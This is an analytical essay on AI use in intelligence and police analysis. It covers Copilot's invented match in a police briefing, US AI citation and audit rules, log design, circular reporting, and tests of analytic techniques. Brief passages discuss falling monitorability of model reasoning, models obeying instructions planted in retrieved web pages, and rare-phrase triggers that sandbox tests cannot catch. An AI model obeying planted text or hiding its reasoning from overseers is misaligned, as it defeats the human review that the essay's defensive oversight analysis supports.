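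In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC is examining whether Guildford failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the document. It stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

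### What people got wrong

The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. The other seven concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax.

| Claim in the police document | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last UK match was against West Ham | There was no such match |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
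| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
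| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, as well as damage to vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The claim about the river reversed the roles of victim and attacker. The force could have corrected it using official Dutch reports that it had already assessed. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption" and admitted that nobody had checked it with Amsterdam.

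Copilot may have contributed more than the invented match. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. It found that AI-derived material had gone into a letter the gold commander sent to the SAG on 10 October. The committee did not identify exactly which claims these were, and Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to AI, so it is unclear how many of the eight errors came from AI. Officers were responsible for checking all of them.

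The false match cannot have influenced the SAG's original advice to ban the fans, because the group gave that advice on 16 October, eight days before it considered the document. Inspectors listened to recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found them much more accurate than the written material. The document mattered because the government had objected to the ban and the SAG's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" based on the document. The IOPC describes the document as underpinning the ban, which fits this reconsideration better than the original advice.

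The inspectorate mainly criticised the force for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The force at first planned to admit Maccabi's supporters. It changed its mind after meeting Dutch commanders online on 1 October and reading the official reports, and afterwards it presented the fans' behaviour as worse than the evidence showed. It apparently consulted no other foreign police. Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police* records the Home Secretary's complaint that officers had not spoken to their counterparts in Greece, Ukraine and Denmark, although Maccabi had played there more recently and with less trouble.

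Officers also had high-confidence intelligence that some local people wanted to "arm themselves" against the visitors, but their presentations to the SAG focused on the risk from Maccabi fans. They consulted representatives of the local Jewish community only after recommending the ban, so they did not hear beforehand from people who might have disputed their picture of the supporters. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. The Home Affairs Committee agreed but could not rule out political pressure.

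Poor records made all of this harder to sort out. Nobody recorded the meeting with the Dutch commanders. The officer who attended took notes by hand, typed them into an email eight days later and threw the originals away. Some of the material in the October document had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it. That was a serious failing, but correcting it might not have kept the match out of the document, since the intelligence manager had found the match.

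Confirmation bias explains the Amsterdam claims better than it explains the invented match. On 5 September the force still expected to receive Maccabi's fans, as O'Hara pointed out to MPs, so it had no ban to justify. The match ended up in the report because staff treated a chatbot's answer as fact and colleagues assumed somebody had checked it.

### Which controls would have caught it

A rule requiring a source link for every claim would have caught the false match earliest. On 5 September the intelligence manager would have had to attach a fixture list or match report, and none existed. Looking for one would probably have taken five minutes. Linking every claim in the October document might have taken an afternoon, but it would also have exposed the error about the river, because the official Dutch report gave a different account. The rule would have to exclude links to the chatbot's own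 answer, and somebody would have to open the links. It would have helped less with claims based on the meeting with the Dutch commanders, because the only surviving record of that meeting was the late email.

A reviewer told to refute the document could have found the error by 23 October. Looking up the match would have taken a minute or two. Comparing the Amsterdam passages with the Dutch reports and telephoning the Dutch police might have taken a day, and the force had just over a week between the SAG's advice and its meeting on 24 October. In November, The Sunday Times put details from the document to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. A reviewer could also have asked why the force had not called Athens or Copenhagen. A complete set of links would not have raised that question, because it covers only the claims in the document.

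Only asking for more justification can make matters worse. On 9 October the SAG's chair asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the gold commander's reply the next day contained several of the false claims about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group had accepted the recommendation on very little evidence and then let the police "further harden" it. Sixteen days before the match, a peer review overseen by Roberts concluded that admitting a reduced number of away fans was the "least worst" option, according to LBC, but the ban stood. As with the CIA's meeting about Curveball, an objection had little effect when nobody had to resolve it before the work went ahead.

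Disclosing the use of AI would have taken seconds, but would not have shown that the match was false. A note in the email of 5 September might have prompted the silver commander, or somebody at the gold meeting twelve days later, to check, but they checked so little else that it is hard to be confident. Staff using an unauthorised tool also have a reason not to mention it. Disclosure would more certainly have helped on 1 December, when Guildford could have answered correctly if the note had stayed with the claim all the way into the document.

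With a log of the prompt, the force could have settled a question in minutes that it took six weeks to answer correctly. The log would not have prevented the error, because nobody would normally have read it until something had gone wrong. But it might also have shown how the intelligence manager worded the prompt, which of the Amsterdam claims came from Copilot, and whether Copilot gave a source. An automatic log would have taken almost no staff time, although the force would have had to store and protect it. A log kept only on approved systems would miss any search on an unapproved tool.

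### Limits of the case and the force's response

The claim was unusually easy to check. Professional football matches leave public records, so anyone who finds no trace of a European fixture can conclude that it did not happen. If a model generates a claim that a general attended a closed meeting, an analyst who finds no confirmation has learned very little, and checking may take weeks or depend on a source who cannot be reached. The police were also using an office chatbot rather than a system built to search an agency's own files, and the case does not show how often either kind of tool makes such errors.

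The invented match also came to light in unusual circumstances. The Prime Minister had publicly criticised the ban, somebody leaked the document to the press, and MPs could recall the chief constable for further questioning. Far fewer people would see a false sentence in a classified assessment, and most of them would be unable to check it.

West Midlands Police afterwards suspended its use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. The suspension removes one tool, but staff had used it without authorisation, and a ban does not make them check information from other sources. None of the Home Affairs Committee's recommendations dealt specifically with AI. The committee asked the force's leaders to promote transparency and attention to detail, and asked the Cabinet Office to consider whether SAGs need more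 guidance on how far to challenge the evidence they receive.

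## The American citation standard for AI-generated material, and proposals for logs

American intelligence analysts have had a public rule for citing chatbots since December 2024. Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01 governs how they cite public and commercial information, and the current version is the first to cover AI. A similar rule would have required staff in Birmingham to name Copilot as the source of the West Ham match.

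The standard, ICS 206-01, adds detail to ICD 206, the general American directive on sourcing. That directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, lists what a citation should contain, such as the page number, the classification and a description of the source. It also tells agencies to report new kinds of source that do not fit the list, so officials can consider writing a standard for them. According to Federal News Network, ICS 206-01 replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The new text is unclassified, so companies, universities and allied services can also train people on it.

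### What an analyst has to cite

ICS 206-01 applies to information that anyone can find or buy, such as newspaper articles and satellite images, and to the intelligence that analysts make from it. MeriTalk reported that it covers both products that use only open sources and all-source products, which mix open and secret material. According to Pangea Research's guide to the standard, a full assessment needs citations that describe the quality of each source, a daily media summary only has to identify its sources, and an internal research database needs no formal citations.

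Analysts who use AI must tell readers enough to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, lists the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and performance figures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. Suppose software searches satellite images of an area containing 120 missile launchers, marks 100 objects as launchers and is right about 90 of them. Its precision is 90/100, or 90 per cent, and its recall is 90/120, or 75 per cent. A reader with both figures knows that one mark in ten is wrong and that the software missed a quarter of the launchers.

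A language model's summary can't be scored so simply. It may get every date right but leave out an important report, and how serious the omission is depends on what the reader wants to know. For generative AI, readers therefore rely heavily on the description of how the analyst used the tool.

Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces one of the standard's examples of such a description. The example names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and gives the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing's history with citations from National Geographic. The prompt shows what the analyst requested, but a model can invent such citations. The standard's example for a think tank is more useful because it includes a warning that guest authors often write from the host's policy position.

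Pangea Research interprets the standard as treating AI tools like sources, with training data equivalent to a human source's access and accuracy rate equivalent to reliability. The comparison works well enough for software that finds launchers, since it produces a new observation, but badly for summaries. If a port worker reports seeing missiles, a model's summary of that report adds no new observation, and citing both can make one source look like two. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation Guide* instead requires students to verify AI output against credible sources and cite those sources. It seems best to combine the two rules, so that the analyst cites the original document for the claim and discloses how the tool was used.

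The standard already does something similar for resold data. If a company supplies social media posts gathered elsewhere and labels them with locations, the citation should identify who created the original data, where it is hosted and what the company changed.

### What the standard leaves out

ICS 206-01 deals with public and commercial information, so it does not clearly cover a model that summarises intercepts or agents' reports on a classified network. ICD 206 governs sourcing for products based on that material, but its text dates from 2015, a decade before ChatDIA.

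A citation also contains much less than a log. The fields that Pangea Research and Zubic describe do not include the documents a model retrieved but did not use, or the changes an analyst made to its draft. A reader could learn from a perfect citation which model wrote a summary, but not what the summary omitted.

An agency must keep, for at least a year, a record of any quickly changing source that shaped a product's conclusions. Zubic mentions longer periods for major products such as National Intelligence Estimates. A chatbot's answer probably counts as a quickly changing source, since the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day. A year seems too short for ordinary products. The CIA, for example, did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004, more than two and a half years after the last of them had circulated. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for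 Open-Source Intelligence* quotes Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's open-source executive, calling the standard the first of several needed updates to the guidance.

About six weeks later, ODNI issued a broader rule, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as ICD 505. It requires agencies to make their AI systems auditable, audit them periodically and track each system's provenance throughout its life. It also provides for a central registry of models and requires agencies to maintain traceability between a system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI.

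ICD 505 comes close to requiring a log but does not clearly require one. An agency could audit a system's overall performance every year without storing any analyst's prompts. The agency's own staff carry out the audit and review the results. The directive also exempts free public tools from most of its provisions if staff use them unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else and in line with other rules. An approved search on a free chatbot would therefore be exempt from most of the directive, although ICS 206-01 would still apply once the result was used in a product.

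In April 2026, both rules were on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI stated above the list that it was reviewing its policies for compliance with executive direction, so the rules may change.

### Pfaff's proposals

In June 2026, Debora Pfaff proposed going further than the American citation standard, with labelled AI contributions, recorded prompts and audit logs. She would also add validation steps and after-action reviews, so that an agency can examine when an AI-derived judgement led to a mistake. Her proposals are short and do not specify what a log should contain, how long an agency should keep it or who may read it.

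Separating the analyst's contributions from the model's is hard, partly because, as Pfaff herself argues, a model influences how analysts frame a problem and then repeatedly affects their reasoning. If an analyst asks for five explanations of a troop movement, picks the third and writes it up in their own words, software will mark the paragraph as entirely human. An easy partial remedy is to have the analyst write down a first view before asking the model. A reviewer could then compare that view with what followed, although an analyst in a hurry could easily write something vague.

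Describing the prompts is a smaller difficulty. A forty-message conversation is too long for a footnote, but a one-line description may leave out the message in which the analyst asked for a firmer conclusion. The obvious solution is to describe the prompts in the product and record their exact wording in the log.

### A record for three sentences

Suppose that an analyst is again writing about Norland, the invented country, with the help of two language models:

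> Norland closed the Port Asker railway to civilian freight on 3 May. Two reports indicate that its army is moving ammunition along the line at night. Norland will likely hold a live-fire exercise at the port within ten days.

A record that combined the American citation rules with Pfaff's log might look like this.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and passage | Railway notice 114, paragraph 2 | Report 07, paragraph 4; partner digest 19, paragraph 9 | None directly; it relies on the first two sentences and last year's assessment of Norland's exercises |
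| Model and version | Model M, 4.2 | Model M, 4.2; Model K, 2.0 | Model M, 4.2 |
| Prompt | "Translate this notice and list any limits on freight" | "Summarise reporting since 1 May on rail traffic to Port Asker", to both models | "What best explains this activity?" |
| Retrieved material | The notice | Six agency reports for Model M; three digests from an allied service for Model K | The first two sentences and four older assessments |
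| Human edit | "Closed the railway" became "closed the railway to civilian freight" | None | "Will hold" became "will likely hold" |
| Approver | Branch chief, 12 May, 16:10 | Branch chief, 12 May, 16:10 | Branch chief, 12 May, 16:10 |

A reviewer can learn much from this without knowing anything about Norland. The analyst caught an exaggeration in the first sentence but left the second unchanged. The model gave the explanation in the third sentence in reply to an open question, and the analyst only softened the verb. The reviewer might ask what other explanations the model offered and whether the analyst had one in mind beforehand.

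The log could also have helped with the earlier paragraph on Norland's missiles. If the model had retrieved a report that crews were repairing a road and left it out of the draft, the report would appear under "retrieved material" but not under "source and passage". Software can list such unused material, but most of it will be irrelevant, so somebody still has to read it to find what matters.

### Two summaries and one report

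The second sentence is the dangerous one. Model M summarised the agency's own reports and Model K summarised digests from an allied service. Both described night-time ammunition trains, so the analyst wrote "two reports". The record can be drawn as a graph in which each arrow means "relies on":

- Sentence 2 → Model M's summary → Report 07 → a railway clerk
- Sentence 2 → Model K's summary → partner digest 19 → Report 07 → a railway clerk

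Both paths lead back to Report 07. The agency had shared it with its ally, whose digest repeated it, and the second model then presented it as news from abroad. This is circular reporting, which can happen even when neither summary contains a false statement.

A program can check for it by tracing every path back to its end and counting the distinct endpoints. That number is an upper limit on how many independent sources a claim has, because two sources may have talked to each other without anyone recording it. Here the limit is one, so the analyst should rewrite the sentence to say that a single source reported the trains, and should reconsider the odds in the third sentence.

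If the clerk turns out to be a fabricator, the agency can also follow the arrows in the same graph forwards, from Report 07 to every summary and product that relied on it. The Silberman-Robb Commission found in 2005 that the agencies could not do this electronically. AI summaries make this tracing more necessary, because a summary may omit the phrases that would help an analyst recognise the report.

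The agency may not be able to draw the arrow this method depends on, because allied services often hide their sources. If digest 19 attributed the story to "a source with access", the graph would show two separate sources and the claim would look corroborated. Software can flag suspicious similarities, such as both documents mentioning 23 wagons. The analyst can also ask the ally only whether the two sources are the same, which is much easier to answer than who the source is.

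### What a record can prove

A log is good evidence of events inside the computer system, such as the software retrieving Report 07 at 14:32, version 4.2 producing a particular sentence or the analyst changing a word. To make later tampering visible, an agency can link the entries with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from text. If *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, its fingerprint is *h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), so each fingerprint depends on the one before. Altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and all the later ones, and an inspector who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere will see that it no longer matches. This method doesn't detect an entry that was misleading when first written.

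The approval time is weaker evidence. If the branch chief approved the draft forty seconds after opening it, an inspector can be fairly sure that nobody checked three sources in that time. An interval of an hour doesn't show that anyone did, because the branch chief may have been doing something else while the draft was open.

A record cannot show that a source supports the claim it is cited for. A model may retrieve a document, write a sentence from what it learned in training, and then cite the document for that sentence. It may also cite the right paragraph but leave out a qualification.

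Tests from 2025 found such errors to be common. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, by Kevin Wu and colleagues, found that the sources cited by GPT-4o with web search failed to support about 30 per cent of the individual statements in its medical answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published later that year by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent. Vendors have since replaced the models in both tests, and an agency's store of numbered reports is better organised than the web. Current systems may do much better on it, but an agency would have to test that itself.

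Even when each citation is likely to be right, most products can contain an error. If each citation has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty citations in a product are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Nearly two in three such products would contain at least one bad citation.

Measuring how often citations are wrong need not take long. An agency could pick 200 citations at random each month and ask people to compare each one with its source. If they found 20 errors, the true error rate would probably lie between about 6 and 14 per cent. That result would give managers a reason to restrict a tool, and analysts some idea of how suspicious to be of its citations.

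A record also cannot establish why the model wrote what it did. Many current models produce reasoning before they answer, and a log can store it. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing from such evidence. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. An agency that moves to a stronger model may therefore find its logs less informative, even if the drafts improve.

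Stored reasoning is still worth keeping because it sometimes exposes a fault. If the model wrote that it was following instructions in a retrieved web page, a reviewer has found a planted document. The lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that the document was clean. For the same reason, a reviewer should not accept a model's tidy account of how it weighed Report 07 as proof that it weighed the report that way.

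### Where the model came from

The record may identify the model as "Model M, 4.2", but that is only a label if the agency knows nothing about how the vendor made it. Sarah Logan wants procurement rules for the whole intelligence sector and a sandbox, an isolated environment where agencies can test a model before relying on it. Common rules would help agencies bargain, particularly in Australia, where a single agency is a small customer for an American company. Vendors might also prefer to answer one set of questions than a different set from each agency.

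Testing in a sandbox needs little help from the vendor. Testers could load old files on a case whose outcome they know, add one fabricated report and see whether the model repeats it as confirmed. They could run the same test after each update. But they could not rule out a fault that appears only in response to a rare phrase chosen by an adversary, since they would have to guess the phrase.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks governments should address this gap through contracts that give them information about a model's data and training. Vendors have reasons to refuse, since their choice of data and their methods are trade secrets, and a detailed list of the data could become evidence in a copyright lawsuit. They can also argue that details of a model's training would help attackers. Agencies want the newest models, which weakens their bargaining position,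 although the size of their contracts helps.

Full disclosure might be less useful than it sounds, because nobody can read trillions of words. An agency could search the data for known disinformation sites, or check how much of it was in Korean, which would bear on Logan's worry about English. If a vendor refused to hand over the data for these searches, the agency's inspectors could perhaps run them on the vendor's premises and take away only the results.

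American rules partly address both proposals. ICD 505 requires agencies to approve each AI system for its particular use and to keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. It also calls for minimum standards on documenting training data, but those standards are required to cover only synthetic, filled-in or augmented data. They need not cover the ordinary web pages where an adversary would plant a story.

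Other American guidance is mainly about legality. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes the difficulty of applying database rules to models, which encode patterns from their training data instead of storing it in the usual sense. In November 2024 ODNI issued interim guidance applying Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence activities, to these models for the first time. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) summarises its requirements as lawful acquisition, safeguards for information about Americans and regular reviews. An agency could meet these requirements without knowing whether anyone had tampered with the training data.

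Some useful contract terms would cost a vendor little, such as advance notice of updates and access to old versions. ICD 505 makes agencies give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes to an AI system that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, which they can hardly do if the vendor changes the model without warning. Access to old versions matters for inspections. If an analyst used version 4.2 on 12 May, an inspector needs that version to rerun the prompt. Even then, the answer may differ slightly because models usually generate text with some randomness, so the log has to contain the original answer as well.

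### Storage, compartments and analysts' time

Storage is the smallest difficulty in keeping logs. Suppose that 5,000 analysts each send 50 prompts a day, and that each prompt, with its retrieved extracts and answer, takes up 200 kilobytes. The logs would grow by 50 gigabytes a day, or about 12.5 terabytes over 250 working days, which fits on a few hard drives. Agents could easily produce a hundred times as much, since they may search and draft many times for one request. An agency could afford the drives but not enough people to read all the logs, so it would have to rely on samples and automatic alerts.

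Secrecy is a much harder problem. Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, which even people with top-secret clearance cannot see without specific permission. A complete log copies extracts from many compartments into one place. Under ICD 505, if an AI might reveal classified data it has encountered, its output by default takes the highest classification and the tightest restrictions of all that data. If a log followed the same rule, very few reviewers could open it. A similar barrier kept Brian Jones from seeing the report that his superiors were relying on in 2002.

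The log can store a document's number and fingerprint in place of its text. A reviewer without access to Report 07 would then see that both summaries lead to the same restricted document, and could challenge the phrase "two reports" without learning who the clerk is. Only someone with access could say whether the document supports the claim. Document numbers still reveal some information, since a reviewer who sees the same restricted report appear in every product on Norland will guess that the agency has a good source there.

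How much time the record takes an analyst depends on which parts are automatic. Software can capture the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and edits without any work by the analyst. Linking each claim to a passage takes longer. The model can suggest the passage, but the link is pointless unless the analyst reads it. At two minutes each, thirty claims take an hour. That is reasonable for a paper that a minister will read next week, but not for a duty analyst with a brief due at five. In an emergency, the analyst could check the key judgements, mark the other claims as unchecked and return to them in the morning.

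Logging may also change what analysts ask. Those who expect an inspector to read their prompts may avoid naive questions or unpopular hypotheses, which are among the better uses of a chatbot. Others may go back to a tool that keeps no log. Police in Birmingham, for example, used a tool that nobody had authorised. An agency could reduce these risks by promising not to use logs in performance reviews and by making the approved tool at least as convenient as the public one.

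### The November 2026 breach

The intrusion into the CIA and ODNI's open-source research system, which The New York Times first reported on 24 November 2026, is a reason to choose carefully where to keep logs.

Little about the breach is on the record. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed it through a source, who said the exposure was limited and did not involve classified networks or information. The CIA declined to comment. According to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026), an unnamed ODNI official said critical capabilities and classified systems had not been disrupted. Volz, Pager and Barnes, in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, wrote that it was unclear what information the intruders had compromised. One of their sources said the agencies had resolved the problem.

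Much of the rest comes from anonymous sources. They told reporters that the breach had also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, and that the intruder had apparently used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool made by a Chinese engineer. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* reported that the intrusion happened several weeks before it was disclosed. It also cited a CNN report that early signs pointed to China, though not necessarily to its government.

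By early December, The New York Times was reporting that officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX against several agencies, including the CIA. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* noted that the FBI's 13 November public alert about the tool had not connected it to these breaches or blamed China for them. The Chinese embassy denied the allegation.

The most important question for logging is whether the intruders saw what analysts had been looking for. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) noted that search histories, saved queries and analysts' notes could be revealing if the system kept them, but that no report had confirmed their exposure. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that searches would give away American priorities and blind spots, but he did not claim that the intruders had obtained such access.

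Prompts would probably reveal more than searches. A search for "Port Asker railway" shows an interest in a place, but a record of the prompt "What best explains this activity?" with the extracts, the answer and the analyst's edits shows what the agency knows, what it doubts and what it is about to tell its government. An adversary could use that record to work out which planted stories the agency had believed.

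Bernstein also explained that open-source systems are hard to secure because they must stay connected to the public internet, which is a reason to keep the log elsewhere. The research system could send each entry over a one-way link to a more secure network and then delete its own copy, so that an intruder would find a day's prompts instead of several years' worth. IBTimes UK, citing the FBI's alert, reported that intruders in some ARTEX attacks gained privileged access in under three hours, so entries held for a nightly transfer may be lost before they are sent.

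The agency could also divide the record, including the citations in the product because readers need them and keeping the prompts and retrieved material in the secure store. Inspectors could open the stored material for a stated reason, and the store would log their visits too. This would be less convenient for analysts, who would have to change networks to see last month's prompts or ask for them.

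## Structured analytic techniques tested on analysts and on language models

An audit log can show that a model interpreted the trains to Port Asker as an exercise, but not whether anyone seriously considered another explanation. Structured analytic techniques (SATs) are supposed to make analysts consider other explanations and record their reasoning. In a key assumptions check, for example, analysts list everything that has to be true for their judgement to hold and ask how sure they are of each item.

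Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, and others developed many of these methods in response to psychological research on bias. The methods were largely optional until the attacks of September 2001 and the Iraq estimate, when agencies made them a standard part of training. American rules require analysts to consider alternatives but do not prescribe a particular technique.

The best-known structured analytic technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). It is meant to counter confirmation bias, since evidence that fits a favoured explanation often fits its rivals just as well, as with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Analysts draw a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. They rate how consistent each item is with each explanation, from −2 to +2, and remove items that fit all the explanations equally well. They then add up only the negative ratings and rank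 the explanation with the least evidence against it first. Finally, they check how far the result depends on a few critical items and list future events that would support or undermine it.

### One table, scored twice

Suppose Norland is building up forces at Port Asker. It may be holding an exercise, preparing to attack a neighbour, or bluffing to win concessions. An analyst has four items of evidence and estimates how likely each item would be under each explanation. The ACH ratings in brackets are derived from those estimates so that the two scoring methods can be compared. An estimate below 20 per cent is rated −2, 20–40 per cent −1, 40–60 per cent 0, 60–80 per cent +1, and anything higher +2.

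| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition trains run at night | 50% (0) | 90% (+2) | 30% (−1) |
| Norland has announced no exercise | 30% (−1) | 90% (+2) | 50% (0) |
| A field hospital opens near the port | 30% (−1) | 70% (+1) | 30% (−1) |
| Officers still go on leave | 90% (+2) | 30% (−1) | 70% (+1) |
| **ACH score (negative ratings only)** | **−2** | **−1** | **−2** |

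By ACH, an attack is the most likely explanation, and the other two are tied.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. It starts from how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the evidence, which is called the base rate. For explanation *H* and evidence *E*₁ to *E*₄, the calculation is

*P*(*H* | *E*₁…*E*₄) ∝ *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E*₁ | *H*) × *P*(*E*₂ | *H*) × *P*(*E*₃ | *H*) × *P*(*E*₄ | *H*),

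with the results scaled to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose that, of 20 similar build-ups in the past, 14 were exercises, two were attacks and four were bluffs.

| | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Product of the four likelihoods | 0.0405 | 0.1701 | 0.0315 |
| Base rate × product | 0.0284 | 0.0170 | 0.0063 |
| **Probability** | **55%** | **33%** | **12%** |

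An exercise now comes first. The base rates cause the disagreement over first place, because with equal base rates Bayes' rule would put an attack first, at 70 per cent. ACH has no step for base rates. It also reduces each percentage to a coarse score and discards the positive scores, so the exercise and the bluff tie even though the exercise is more than four times as likely.

The probabilities matter here as well as the ranking. A minister would want to know about a one-in-three chance of war, even though it counts as "unlikely" under ICD 203.

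The result of Bayes' rule is only as reliable as the numbers an analyst puts into it. If Norland were clever enough to let its officers go on leave as a deception, the chance of seeing them on leave before an attack might be 60 per cent instead of 30. An attack would then be the most likely explanation, at 50 per cent against 41 for an exercise, but the analyst cannot look up the true figure for leave. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the items of evidence are independent given the explanation, which would be wrong if, say, a single railway clerk had reported both the trains and the hospital.

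### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. The researchers randomly chose half to receive a half-day of ACH training and then use the technique. The others worked as they liked and trained later.

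The task was to decide which of four tribes a man from an invented region belonged to. The analysts learned that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. They also learned what share of each tribe had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, and which of these the man had. By Bayes' rule, assuming that the characteristics were independent, the man was most likely to be from the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent, followed by Dengo at 31, Bango at 15 and Acanda at 8.

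Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36 per cent) chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33 per cent). Blind guessing would give 25 per cent. ACH seems to have drawn attention away from the base rates, which only three of the analysts using it took into account, compared with 13 in the other group. Most of the ACH group also broke the method's central rule, which is to rely solely on the evidence against each tribe. Only five followed it, while 19 also counted the evidence for each tribe. Dhami and colleagues see some merit in counting both, since it uses more of the information.

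In a questionnaire afterwards, the analysts gave a probability for each tribe. The four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 154 per cent without ACH and 177 per cent with it. The average estimate was off by 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it. Chance could explain both differences between the groups.

These estimates were poor, as two simple comparisons show. Someone who ignored all the information and gave each tribe 25 per cent would have been off by 13.5 points on average. Someone who copied the population shares would have been off by 9.5 points, but would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely.

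ACH did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were informative. The ratings of those who used it had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But within the ACH group, those who rated the evidence better were not noticeably more accurate about the tribes.

The experiment was too small to rule out that ACH slightly improves accuracy. The effect could plausibly be anything from a gain of about two points to a loss of about 11. The experiment also gave the analysts all four hypotheses, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise miss, which may be its most valuable use. Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH fails on such a neat problem, it should do worse on messy real ones. This argument is convincing for scoring hypotheses but less so for coming up with them.

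Other tests of ACH have been no more encouraging. Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. An earlier study of 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in those without analytic experience. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) made the task more realistic by varying source reliability, and again found no advantage for ACH.

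In 2018, Welton Chang and colleagues made a broader case against SATs, arguing that a technique designed to counter one bias can produce the opposite one. An analyst who has learned to fear overconfidence may become too timid, and research on real strategic forecasts has found intelligence analysts underconfident. They also suspected that dividing a judgement into many small ones adds inconsistency. The British experiment supports this, since only one of the 25 analysts using ACH applied its rating scale consistently, compared with four of the nine others whose scoring the researchers could check. But David Mandel, who co-authored two of the experiments described here, also co-authored the critique, so more tests by people with no stake in the argument would be useful.

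### What did improve accuracy

Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to total 100 per cent improved accuracy more than training them in ACH did. For example, if an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, so five points are subtracted from each. This adjustment reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it to nine points.

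Part of that improvement arises because averaging pulls estimates towards the middle. The researchers found that averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also brought their ranking of the tribes closer to the correct order, which did not happen with the random numbers. Most of the reduction in error came from combining the answers of only two or three people.

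An agency could copy this by asking three analysts to write down their odds separately before they discuss a case, which would take each of them a few minutes. The benefit would shrink if all three had just read the same model's summary.

Brief training also improves forecasting. *Developing expert political judgment (2016)* reports on a four-year series of tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people predicted geopolitical events. Less than an hour of training against common biases improved their Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with a control group. A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. This is stronger evidence than results from a puzzle about invented tribes, because the forecasters faced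 real uncertainty and were scored against actual outcomes.

### The argument from transparency

Defenders of ACH can reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose, because the table also gives colleagues something specific to dispute. A reviewer who thinks Norland would keep its officers on leave as a deception can challenge one number instead of the whole assessment. In 2002, an analyst filling in a column for "no mobile plants exist" would have had to write down how well years of fruitless searches fitted that hypothesis.

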